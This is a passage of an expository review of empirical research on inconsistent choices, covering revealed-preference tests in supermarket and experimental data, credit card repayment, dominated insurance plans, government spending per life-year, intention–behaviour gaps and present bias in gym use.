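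Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions, and that this ability affects how much wealth people accumulate. The result is compatible with that conclusion, but it doesn't establish that consistency causes wealth. They measured consistency once, at about the same time as wealth, so wealth could instead make people more consistent. People with savings get more practice at dividing money between investments, which is what the experiment asked them to do. A third factor could also produce both, such as good schooling, since the records show people's level of education but not its quality. Choi and colleagues say it is impossible to control for everything that might influence wealth.

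The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to well over 30% more wealth. The main analysis used the logarithm of wealth, so it left out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, where bad decisions might have mattered most. When the economists measured wealth in euros to include these households, the association was still large but not quite significant at the 5% level.

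### Supermarket baskets

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the money pump index to the grocery purchases of 494 American households over 26 periods. Kader reanalysed the same records and reported that 396 of the households (80%) violated GARP, which requires perfect consistency.

The amounts of money were much smaller than one might expect from that figure. The index averaged 6.1% among the households that violated GARP, so the imaginary trader would make about $6 on $100 of contradictory purchases. The index was at least 8.1% for a quarter of these households, and the highest was 28%. The efficiency scores in the same study averaged 0.976, so shrinking budgets by 2.4% was enough to remove the contradictions in a typical household.

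The 6.1% is an approximation. Echenique, Lee and Shum counted only cycles of two, three or four purchases, because the number of possible cycles grows so fast that 25 purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of length ten. If longer cycles had been more costly, the 6.1% would have been too low. Kader devised a way to estimate the average over cycles of every length by sampling them at random, and obtained 6.07%, so leaving out longer cycles does not explain why the losses are small. The method also reproduced the exact answer for all 75 households where it was already known.

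Echenique, Lee and Shum concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis that consumers are rational from their data. But Choi and colleagues point out that grocery records can lack the power to detect inconsistency. Suppose a shopper's food budget doubles while prices stay the same, and she spends all of it each year. Her purchases in the two years can't violate GARP, whatever she buys, because she couldn't have afforded this year's basket last year. Her purchases can contradict each other only if the budgets cross, meaning that in each year she could afford some baskets that she couldn't afford in the other. Grocery prices often change too little, relative to total spending, for this to happen much.

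Economists check the power of a test by simulating random choices from the same budgets. If the random choices also score 0.97, the same score from real people is no evidence of consistency.

### The same shoppers in a supermarket and an experiment

If consistency is a general ability, someone consistent in an investment task should also be consistent when buying food. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, were the first to compare the same people in both settings. They used records from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China to identify 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month in 2019 and 2020. Of these customers, 1,055 took part in an experiment at their local branches in 2021. Each made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, much as in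 the Dutch study.

For the supermarket score, the economists treated each month as one choice between two goods, kilograms of meat and kilograms of vegetables. The average efficiency score was almost the same in the experiment (0.941) and the supermarket (0.946). But random choosers scored much higher with the supermarket budgets, as the table shows. Its last column shows how far the average real person's score was along the way from the random score to a perfect 1.

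| Setting | Average score | Average score of random choosers | People with no violations | Distance covered from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel, investment task | 0.881 | 0.659 | 22.8% | 65% |
| Chinese shoppers, investment task | 0.941 | 0.635 | 28.2% | 84% |
| Chinese shoppers, supermarket | 0.946 | 0.847 | 15.5% | 65% |

So the shoppers were less consistent in the supermarket than the raw scores suggest. In a stricter test, Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's own spending shares between rounds or months thousands of times, and counted someone as approximately maximising utility if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records were more consistent than the real one. In the experiment 77% of people met this standard, but in the supermarket only 23% did. A household that doesn't shop at random can still fail, for example if it spends nearly the same share on meat every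 month, because shuffling then hardly changes its record. Even so, the records of about three-quarters of these shoppers contain no clear evidence that they adjusted their purchases consistently to monthly prices.

The two scores were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.011. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shoppers ranked in the same order in both settings, and 0 that there was no tendency either way. With 1,055 people, a true correlation much above 0.05 is unlikely. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with other indices, including the money pump index, with corrections for the power of each shopper's budgets, and with stronger assumptions about preferences. Across twelve versions, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.05. People who met the 5% standard in the experiment were no more likely than the rest to meet it in the supermarket.

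An investment task differs from a shopping trip because it involves risk and because it takes place in an experiment. To separate these two differences, Chen and colleagues recruited another 302 customers and gave each three tasks of 22 decisions: the investment task, dividing money with another participant, and spending 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes at varying prices. Consistency in the investment task had a correlation of 0.41 with consistency in sharing money and 0.31 with consistency in buying food. The correlation between consistency in sharing money and consistency in buying food was 0.25.

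People's consistency in the investment task predicted how consistently they bought food in an experiment, but not in a shop. Consistency seems to depend more on the setting than on what people are choosing.

Supermarket customers' consistency in one set of purchases was only weakly related to their consistency in another. For 938 customers with four years of records, Chen and colleagues compared consistency scores from two of the years with scores from the other two and found correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. Correlations between scores for different pairs of foods, such as snacks and meat versus vegetables and fruit, ranged from −0.05 to 0.17.

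### Is consistency a general trait?

A rough calculation suggests that noise in the supermarket scores doesn't fully explain why they don't correlate with the investing and sharing scores. If all the scores reflected a single trait plus noise, the correlation between the two settings should be close to the geometric mean of the correlations within each. Investing and sharing scores correlate at 0.41, and supermarket scores from different years at about 0.15 on average, so the expected correlation is √(0.41 × 0.15), or about 0.25. The actual correlation was −0.01, so whatever makes a person's scores agree within one setting evidently doesn't carry over to the other.

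Part of the agreement in the experiment may come from participants using the same rule of thumb on similar screens. When the two prices were close, about a quarter of participants consistently picked options near the middle of the list. Of those who did so in the investment task, 45% also did so when sharing money, compared with 20% of everyone else. Someone who always splits a budget evenly will score very well on consistency without having weighed one good against the other, and she might not use the same rule when buying groceries.

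Different factors also predicted consistency in the two settings. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. In the experiment, people contradicted themselves less in the second half than in the first. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at avoiding allocations that were worse than an available alternative at any level of risk tolerance, but they were not clearly more consistent by the GARP test. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be made up of several skills, just as psychologists distinguish the ability to solve new problems from knowledge gained through experience.

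This weakens the Dutch economists' interpretation of their wealth result more than the result itself. Dividing points between two accounts is a small investment problem, so people who do it well could also manage savings well while being no better than anyone else at buying groceries. That overlap between the task and managing savings would be enough to produce a correlation with wealth. The Dutch and Chinese samples may also differ in some way that matters, since Chen and colleagues studied frequent customers of one supermarket chain, 80% of them women, and didn't examine their wealth.

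The comparison does not rule out a broader trait that supermarket records measure badly. Economists can't see the budget a shopper had in mind, so they have to reconstruct it from what she bought, and the method they use affects the result.

### How much of the inconsistency is real?

Chen and colleagues calculated the price of meat for each shopper by dividing what she spent on meat in a month by its weight. But if she buys mince in May and steak in June, the price of meat appears to rise even if no shop price has changed. Her apparent response to price is then partly a change in what she wanted to eat, and she can fail the GARP test without having contradicted herself. When the economists repeated the analysis with only pork and leafy vegetables, the correlations hardly changed. The goods within these categories are more alike, but pork still comes in many cuts.

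Tastes can also change during the two years a record covers, and a test for a single ranking throughout may count the change as inconsistency. Chen and colleagues checked for such changes by scoring two seasons separately and then together. Combining spring with autumn lowered efficiency scores by 1.2 percentage points, while combining two random sets of months of the same size lowered them by 0.9. Tastes do seem to differ in spring, when shoppers bought relatively more vegetables. But the extra 0.3 points are small compared with the 5.4 points by which the average shopper fell short of a perfect score over the two years.

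Combining many products into a few categories can also hide contradictions. Suppose a shopper pays extra for brand A of coffee one week and extra for brand B the next, for no reason she could give. If an economist adds both purchases to a monthly total for drinks, the total won't show the conflict. Grouping products this way relies on two assumptions that aren't obviously true: that people rank categories such as meat and vegetables independently of everything else they buy, and that they choose sensibly within each category.

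Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used a year of barcode scans from 1,664 Danish households, in a dataset covering more than 49,000 products. They treated each day's shopping as a separate choice, without aggregating purchases. They estimate that the average household wastes almost half of its day-to-day budget through inconsistent choices. The average efficiency and money pump figures from monthly or otherwise aggregated supermarket records imply that households waste only 2% to 6%.

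The true figure probably lies between these estimates, but no one has yet shown where. Aggregated records hide contradictions within each category, but daily records have other problems. A household that bought coffee on Monday has less use for coffee on Tuesday, even at a better price, and a test that assumes the same ranking every day may count passing up that price as waste. Daily records also include a product's price only on days when the household buys it. For the average household, 98% of the prices are missing, so the estimate depends on how the method deals with the gaps.

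Crawford and Pless argue that the inconsistency can't be just an artefact of daily data, because it varies with people's state of mind. Households whose main shopper reported stress or worry about money wasted less than others in similar financial circumstances, perhaps because worried people pay more attention to prices. This is good evidence that the measure detects some real difference between households. But the difference could be in how often people shop or how much they store at home, and neither would mean that half the money was wasted.

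## Inconsistent trade-offs in borrowing, insurance and public spending

An economist has to work out what a household wanted before judging whether it wastes money on groceries. Debt is easier to judge, because hardly anyone would rather owe £100 at 25% interest than at 15%. When people choose the more expensive debt anyway, they lose a definite sum of money, though they may get something in return that the records don't show.

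### Savings beside credit card debt

Suppose a woman keeps £3,000 in a savings account at 1% interest while owing £3,000 on a credit card at 19%. Over a year she earns £30 and pays £570, so holding both costs her £540. She is also trading present money for future money at two very different rates. She gets £1.01 next year for each pound she saves today, but owes £1.19 next year for each pound she borrows today.

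Many households have credit card debt while keeping money in low-interest accounts, which economists call co-holding. Gross and Souleles (2002), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, found that more than 90% of American households with card debt also had money in a checking or savings account. Most people need some cash to get through the month, but about a third of these households had more than a month's income in such accounts. Telyukova (2013), in *Household Need for Liquidity and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, counted only households with substantial amounts of both card debt and deposits. These households made up 27% of American households in 2001, and on average they paid 14% on their debt while earning 1% or 2% on their deposits.

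The best explanation of why a consistent household would keep savings while owing credit card debt is that cash can pay for things a card can't, such as rent to a landlord who doesn't take cards. A card company can also cut a customer's limit, so someone who uses her savings to clear her debt may be unable to borrow the money back if she loses her job. Telyukova's model, in which households keep cash for such purposes, accounted for roughly half of the households with both savings and card debt.

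Some of the others may be protecting themselves from their own spending. Gathergood and Weber (2014), in *Self-control, financial literacy & the co-holding puzzle*, found that 12% of households in a British survey owed an average of £3,800 that they could have repaid at once from their savings. These households had above-average incomes, education and financial knowledge, so most of them presumably knew what the debt was costing. They also reported more impulsive spending. Someone who expects to run up the debt again may prefer to leave the card near its limit and the savings untouched. If so, she is paying the £540 a year to keep her later spending consistent with her present plans.

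### Splitting repayments between two cards

Neither of these explanations helps much when people decide how to divide a payment between two credit cards, because the same total leaves their bank account however they divide it. The cheapest method is to pay the minimum on both cards and put everything else towards the one with the higher interest rate until it is clear. Many people instead seem to pay each card in proportion to what they owe on it, which Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, call balance matching. If the balances are q₁ and q₂ and the payments are p₁ and p₂, a person who matches balances pays

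p₁/(p₁ + p₂) = q₁/(q₁ + q₂).

Suppose a man has £400 to put towards two cards this month:

| | Balance | Interest rate | Minimum payment | Payment under balance matching | Payment under the cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card A | £1,000 | 25% | £25 | £100 | £325 |
| Card B | £3,000 | 15% | £75 | £300 | £75 |

Balance matching leaves him owing £900 on card A and £2,700 on card B, which would cost £630 in interest over the next year if he paid nothing more. The cheapest method leaves £675 and £2,925, which would cost £607.50. He owes £3,600 either way, so he has chosen to pay £22.50 more without getting anything in return, and he will probably make the same choice next month. Each pound he pays off card B saves him 15p a year, whereas the same pound would have saved him 25p on card A.

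Gathergood and colleagues studied records from 2013 and 2014 for 1.4 million British cardholders. Their main analysis covers people who owed money on exactly two cards, with interest rates that differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. To pay the least interest, these people should have put 97.1% of their payments above the minimum towards the card with the higher rate. They put 51.5% towards it, almost exactly what one would expect if they had ignored interest rates. Inexperience with credit cards probably does not explain this. Ponce and co-authors found in 2017 that Mexican cardholders misdirected 50% of their payments above the minimum. The British figure was 46%, although credit cards have been available in Britain since 1966 and are far more common there than in Mexico.

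The losses were modest for most people. Gathergood and colleagues compared the interest people paid with what they would have paid if they had moved their debt to their cheapest cards, within their credit limits. The average saving was £65 a year for people with two cards and £248 for those with five, though one in ten of those with five could have saved £927 or more. These averages leave out many cardholders, such as those with no debt to move, and counting them cuts the two-card average to about a third. But the records came from only five card issuers, so some people probably had other cards and could have saved more.

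A saving of £65 a year might not be worth the effort. If working out the best split took 20 minutes a month, or four hours a year, the saving would come to about £16 an hour, which some people would reasonably turn down. But if effort were the reason, people should split their payments better when more money is at stake. Gathergood and colleagues found no sign of this, even when the interest rates were more than 15 percentage points apart or the monthly payment was as high as £800. People also did no better as they got used to a new card, or when the two payments were due close together.

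These comparisons don't completely rule out effort as an explanation, because the stakes weren't randomly assigned. Gathergood and colleagues also note that to explain the behaviour, an effort repeated every month could be small, but a single effort to learn the right rule would have to be enormous. The single effort seems the more realistic assumption, since people need to learn "pay the minimum on everything and the rest on the highest rate" only once.

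Balance matching fits the records much better than effort does. It captured more than half of the predictable variation in payments, and individuals tended to stick with it from month to month. The habit may come from card statements, which usually display the balance more prominently than the interest rate. *How Do Americans Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) found that Americans match balances too, but the credit records it used contain no interest rates, so they can't be used to measure how much the habit costs borrowers.

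Some people knowingly pay extra interest by clearing their smallest debt first. A few financial advisers recommend this because paying off a debt is encouraging, and someone who follows the advice could accept the extra interest to stay motivated, though this method explained little of how the British cardholders split their payments. The remaining possibility is that they didn't know their interest rates, in which case their preferences may have been coherent. But the rates were on their statements, and they kept making the same costly trade. This is among the clearest examples of an inconsistent trade-off in the financial decisions that economists have studied.

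### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

Some employees pay extra for a dominated health insurance plan, meaning one that leaves them worse off than another available plan however much care they need. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American company who could choose their deductible, the amount a patient pays for care each year before the insurer contributes. The plans otherwise differed only in price, and the company had set the prices so that nearly every low-deductible plan was dominated.

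To see how this can happen, suppose that cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $600 a year to the premium, and that the insurer pays for everything above the deductible:

| Cost of care in the year | Total extra cost with the $1,000 deductible | Total extra cost with the $500 deductible | Loss from choosing the $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| $500 | $500 | $1,100 | $600 |
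| $1,000 or more | $1,000 | $1,100 | $100 |

The lower deductible costs more in every row, so neither poor health nor fear of large bills can justify choosing it. Yet most of the employees chose dominated plans, and the extra they paid was equal to 24% of their premiums. Most did not switch to a better plan the following year.

A shortage of cash could still be a reason. Premiums come out of each pay packet, but a patient who breaks a leg in January may owe the whole deductible at once. Someone without savings might sensibly pay $600 in instalments to avoid a sudden bill for an extra $500. Bhargava and his co-authors tested this kind of explanation with hypothetical choices, and also whether the long menu had confused people. They concluded that neither was the main reason, and that many employees didn't understand how the insurance worked.

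A person who misunderstands deductibles can have coherent preferences but a false belief about which plan satisfies them. She may assume that a more expensive plan must be better for someone, which is a sensible rule for most purchases but a poor one for health insurance. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor examined American firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan, and estimated that the high-deductible plan financially dominated the other at roughly half of them.

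Many employees also save too little in a pension to collect their employer's full matching contribution. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) investigates how this is related to choosing dominated health plans, using four years of records and a survey of staff at a large public university. Finding both choices in the same person would not show what caused them. Someone short of cash might avoid locking money in a pension and also choose a dominated plan for fear of a large medical bill, while someone confused by the benefits booklet could make both choices by mistake.

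### Attitudes to risk across insurance policies

Insurance choices can also conflict even when none of them is a mistake on its own. Suppose a household has a 4% chance of making a claim on its home insurance this year and a 10% chance of making one on its car insurance. It pays $25 to reduce its home deductible by $250, which saves it $10 a year on average, but refuses to pay $40 for the same reduction on the car, which would save it $25 on average. Either purchase costs $15 more than it returns on average, but the car purchase would protect the household two and a half times as often. According to the standard theory, a household cautious enough to buy the first reduction should also want the second.

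Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, compared the deductibles that households chose for their car and home insurance. They estimated each household's chance of a claim and worked out how much risk aversion its deductibles implied. They rejected the hypothesis that each household had the same attitude to risk across its policies, and many households seemed more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

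That test assumes that people know their chances of making a claim. If the household in the example thinks it has only a 6% chance of a car claim, it expects the lower deductible to save $15, and refusing to pay $40 for it is consistent with its choice about the home. Many drivers probably think they are safer than they are. The test also assumes expected utility theory, and people may instead give small probabilities more weight than that theory allows. A household that treats a 4% chance as if it were 10%, and a 10% chance as if it were 15%, would value the lower deductible at $25 for the home and $37.50 for the car. It would make exactly these choices while ranking its options by one consistent rule.

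*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, reviews many such alternatives to expected utility. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) analysed deductible choices in three kinds of insurance, using a model that includes several of these alternatives. They assumed that each household's preferences were stable and asked what those preferences could be. So the same sort of data can be evidence against stable preferences under one theory and help to measure them under another.

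In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied thousands of employees at the aluminium company Alcoa, who had made five decisions about insurance and one about how to invest their pensions. Employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the others. A person's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice better than detailed demographic information or past claims did. The link between insurance choices and pension investments was considerably weaker. Using a simple model, the researchers estimated that at most 30% of the employees made choices that could be consistent across all six decisions.

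These findings are compatible with those on home and car insurance, because Einav and colleagues mainly compared how people ranked against their peers. If everyone paid twice as much to avoid a $250 loss at home as to avoid one on the road, people would rank in the same order of caution for both, even though each person traded money for safety at two different rates.

The size of the possible loss seems to matter too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' deductibles in three property policies with the limits they chose in two liability policies, which cover much larger losses. The ranking of households was stable across decisions with similar stakes but not when the stakes were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for consistency itself, which carried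 over between similar tasks but not from an experiment to a supermarket.

### The price of a year of life

Governments also trade money for years of life at very different rates. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on pollution. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per life-year for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

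Suppose a government spends $10 million on a screening programme that costs $50,000 per life-year saved, and another $10 million on a pollution rule that costs $1 million per life-year saved. The first saves 200 life-years and the second saves 10. Moving $5 million from the rule to the screening programme would lose 5 life-years and gain 100, so the same $20 million would save 305 life-years instead of 210. This gain depends on there being more people who could benefit from screening at the same cost. Once everyone at high risk has been screened, each additional life-year costs more.

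Tengs and Graham did this calculation in 1996 for 185 measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have prevented another 60,200. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that the government had never adopted many of the expensive environmental measures in the data. A government is not being inconsistent when it rejects a rule that would cost $1 billion per life-year. Pollution rules also prevent illness and protect wildlife, benefits that a comparison of life-years leaves out.

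*Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England during 2000–20* (Naci and co-authors, 2025) estimates that the National Health Service spent £75.1 billion on new drugs and gained 3.75 million quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health, at about £20,000 each. Spending the money on existing services would have gained 5 million QALYs, at about £15,000 each. The loss of 1.25 million QALYs depends on a difficult estimate of what existing services would have achieved with more money. The gap between £15,000 and £20,000 is far smaller than the gaps in the American data, probably in part because the institute that recommends the drugs exists to make such comparisons.

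The government has reasons besides health for buying new drugs. Higher prices may encourage companies to develop better medicines, and governments also use drug spending to attract investment. Someone who objects to the £5,000 difference has to decide how much those aims are worth, just as an observer of the taxi rider has to ask whether she was late for an interview.

Inconsistency in a government is also different evidence from inconsistency in a person, because everyone in the government may be consistent. One official may apply a pollution law faithfully while another spends a hospital budget well, and neither has the authority to move money to the other. Even when people with coherent rankings decide everything together, their majority votes can form a cycle, which leaves the group without a coherent ranking. Suppose three ministers vote on whether to fund screening, road safety or clean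 air. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers road safety, then clean air, then screening, and the third prefers clean air, then screening, then road safety. Screening beats road safety by two votes to one, road safety beats clean air by two to one, and clean air beats screening by two to one.

The man with two credit cards has no such excuse. He can see both statements together and move the money himself, and he alone pays the interest. If he still pays off the debt with the lower interest rate first, the conflict is in his own decisions, and he could remove it without persuading anyone else.

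## Plans compared with what people then do

The man with two credit cards may never have decided how to split his payments, in which case he broke no plan. To find out whether people act against their plans, researchers have to ask them what they intend to do and check later whether they did it. Very often people did not, but it is harder to tell whether they failed to do what they still wanted or had changed their minds.

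### The gap between intention and behaviour

People who intend to exercise are more likely to do so, but the link is only moderately strong. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and exercise. Squaring that gives 0.17, so differences in intention account for about 17% of the variation in exercise. Even this may overstate the effect of intentions, since someone who runs every morning out of habit will also say she intends to run.

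Experiments can test how much intentions affect behaviour by changing people's intentions and measuring what they then do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but scored higher than only 64% on the behaviour itself.

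Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, compare this result with two later reviews. McDermott and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating and found almost the same effects, 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a wider gap, with effects of 0.45 on intentions and 0.15 on behaviour, but they reviewed only 11 experiments, all on exercise.

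None of these figures measures inconsistency. Behaviour also depends on free time, money and the weather, so a change in people's intentions would produce a smaller change in their behaviour, in standard deviations, even if nobody's resolve weakened. Some of the change in behaviour probably didn't come from intentions. Webb and Sheeran found 15 other experiments that didn't change intentions, and behaviour in those still shifted by 0.20 standard deviations.

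Counting the people who don't follow through is more informative. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites Sheeran's estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act don't. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so at the follow-up.

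Some of these people had dropped the intention by then. Conner and Norman describe a study by Conner and Godin in which intention correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among people whose intentions did not. Others met obstacles. Intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because they have less time and money to act on them. So the 47% includes an unknown number of people who changed their plans or couldn't carry them out, and only the rest still meant to act and could have, but didn't.

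### Desires people try to resist

Asking people at the moment of temptation comes closer to observing that group. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults from around Würzburg, Germany, mostly students, a device that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it and how much it conflicted with their other goals.

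Participants reported 7,827 desires. About 47% conflicted at least a little with another goal, and participants tried to resist 42% of all desires. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they tried to resist. They therefore acted on a desire despite trying to resist it in about 7% of cases (0.42 × 0.17). That is nearly three times per person over the week, though the signals covered only about a quarter of each fourteen-hour day.

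Participants gave in more often to stronger desires, acting on about 26% of the resisted desires that they rated irresistible and 11% of those that they rated 1 on the seven-point scale. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke the same data down by type of desire and found that people acted on 42% of the desires to use media that they had tried to resist. Participants were also bad at resisting the desire to work, which suggests that temptation is not always opposed to duty.

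The 7% doesn't measure how many acts were weak-willed, because the study counted any reason not to act on a desire as a conflict. A nap can conflict with finishing an essay and still be the best use of the next half hour. Someone who tries to resist and then gives in may also have decided that resisting was pointless. However, participants rated the conflict after reporting whether they had given in, so some may have played it down to excuse themselves.

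The participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about self-control were no better than others at resisting their desires. They had weaker desires, felt less conflict and tried to resist less often, and they wanted the kinds of things that independent raters judged less problematic. *Beyond Resistance* (2026) describes an experiment by Imhoff and co-authors in which people with high self-control ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that required restraint. Their advantage may therefore come mostly from habits and surroundings that keep conflicts from arising. Preventing conflicts is still a coherence mechanism, though people usually picture one in which a person notices a conflict and overrules one side of it.

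### Present bias

Economists usually explain broken plans with a model of present bias. If u₀ is the utility someone gets today, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, she values the whole sequence today at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks each payoff a little more for every day of delay. The factor β represents present bias and multiplies every later payoff by the same amount, so a β of 1 means no bias.

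Suppose a woman has a β of 0.5 and no other discounting, so δ is 1. Filling in a tedious form would take 6 units of effort and bring her a benefit of 10 units the next day. On Monday, both the effort and the benefit of doing it on Tuesday are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 10 = 2, and she decides to do it then. On Tuesday, the effort is in the present and counts in full, so the task is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and she puts it off. Doing it on Wednesday again looks worth 2, so she can go on like this for weeks, sincerely intending each day to do it the next.

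Ordinary impatience can't produce this mismatch between plan and action. If she had no present bias but halved the value of everything for each day of delay, the task would be worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 on Monday and −6 + 5 = −1 on Tuesday. Both values are negative, so she would neither plan to do the task nor do it.

A person with present bias plans a task and then puts it off whenever the payoff is larger than the cost c but smaller than c/β. If the cost is 6 and β is 0.5, she puts off tasks with a payoff between 6 and 12, but she will fill in a form with a payoff of 15 on the day she planned to.

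Her response depends on whether she foresees the problem. If she knows that her β is 0.5, she can work out on Monday that she won't fill in the form on Tuesday, and she should be willing to give up as much as 2 units to force herself to do it. If she thinks her β is 0.8, she expects the task to be worth −6 + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on Tuesday and sees no need to force herself. Economists call her sophisticated in the first case and partly naive in the second.

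### Paying for a gym and not going

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied three years of attendance records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Two of the clubs sold a pass of ten visits for $100. Members who instead chose a contract with a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 for each visit they could expect to make. Eighty per cent of the monthly members would have paid less by the visit. The average member without a subsidy could have saved about $600 over the whole membership, out of roughly $1,400. (Most members had subsidised or cheaper contracts, so these losses describe fewer than 900 people.)

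The contract would have been a good deal if members had gone as often as they expected. They predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a fee of $70 to $85 works out to $7 to $9 a visit, which is less than with the pass, so their choice of contract was consistent with their mistaken forecast.

A more self-aware member might also choose the monthly fee, because each visit is then free and she has one less excuse for staying at home. But that doesn't explain why monthly members let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which would cost someone on a $70 fee about $160. They were also 17% more likely than annual members to stay enrolled for over a year. This is odd, because an annual contract cost as much as ten months on the monthly one, so monthly members were paying extra for the freedom to leave.

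DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is overconfidence, either about self-control or about how efficiently people will get things done in future. Cancelling, like the woman's form, is a small chore whose benefit comes later. They acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. A dislike of paying at the door would explain the choice of contract, and forgetfulness would explain the late cancellations, but neither explains why people expected to go more than twice as often as they did.

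### Present bias for effort and for money

Gym members can miss planned visits for many reasons, so a cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only when people decide. In *Working Over Time* (2013, final version 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had students in Berkeley transcribe blurry Greek letters and play short games of Tetris over several weeks. In the first week, the students divided about 50 tasks of each kind between the second and third weeks. In the second week, just before the work began, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw decided which of these choices they had to carry out. All the students had tried the tasks beforehand, and everyone who finished received $100 at the end, however they had split the work.

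When planning ahead, the 80 students in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week. When the day came, they assigned 24.1, or 9% fewer, which corresponds to a β of 0.89. When the same students divided money between earlier and later dates, β was between 0.97 and 0.99. Money is a poor test of present bias because people can borrow and save, so they need not enjoy $20 on the day they receive it. But they experience the effort of a task, such as playing Tetris, when they do it.

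Unexpected events don't easily explain the 9%. Some students will have been busier than they expected that week, but others will have been freer, and the two should roughly cancel out. But a student who always expects next week to be quieter would behave the same way without any present bias.

The economists estimated that 56% of the students were present-biased about work, while 29% were biased the other way and took on more work when the day came than they had planned. Some of that 29% may have enjoyed Tetris, and some of the variation among students is probably noise. Students' bias about work was almost uncorrelated with their bias about money (−0.05).

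Later work supports the main contrast but raises some doubts about its size. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, put β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, with effort somewhere between. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from studies with the same kind of allocation task. They also found that the type of reward mattered most, but the difference shrank when they corrected for researchers' tendency to report the more striking results. The exact timing of payment also matters. *How Soon is Now?* reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya. β for money was between 0.90 and 0.92 when the payment reached their phones straight after the session, but there was no clear bias when it came at the close of the business day.

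The table applies these estimates to the woman's form. Its last column gives the payoffs for which someone would agree in advance to a cost of 6 but refuse on the day.

| Source of β | β | Plans it, then puts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues, money | 0.974 | 6.00 to 6.16 |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.938 | 6.00 to 6.40 |
| Augenblick and colleagues, effort | 0.888 | 6.00 to 6.76 |
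| Cheung and colleagues, non-monetary rewards | 0.750 | 6.00 to 8.00 |
| Worked example | 0.500 | 6.00 to 12.00 |

If the estimate for effort is right, present bias overturns only plans whose benefits barely outweighed the effort. A bias that small seems unable to explain why so many people abandon exercise, since its benefits presumably far outweigh the effort. Either the bias is stronger for exercise than for transcribing Greek, or something else also leads people to quit.

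### Commitment devices

Someone who expects to break a plan can use a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises a choice she thinks she will later want to make. A person whose plans and actions always agreed would not need one, so economists have often treated demand for these devices as evidence that people know about their own present bias.

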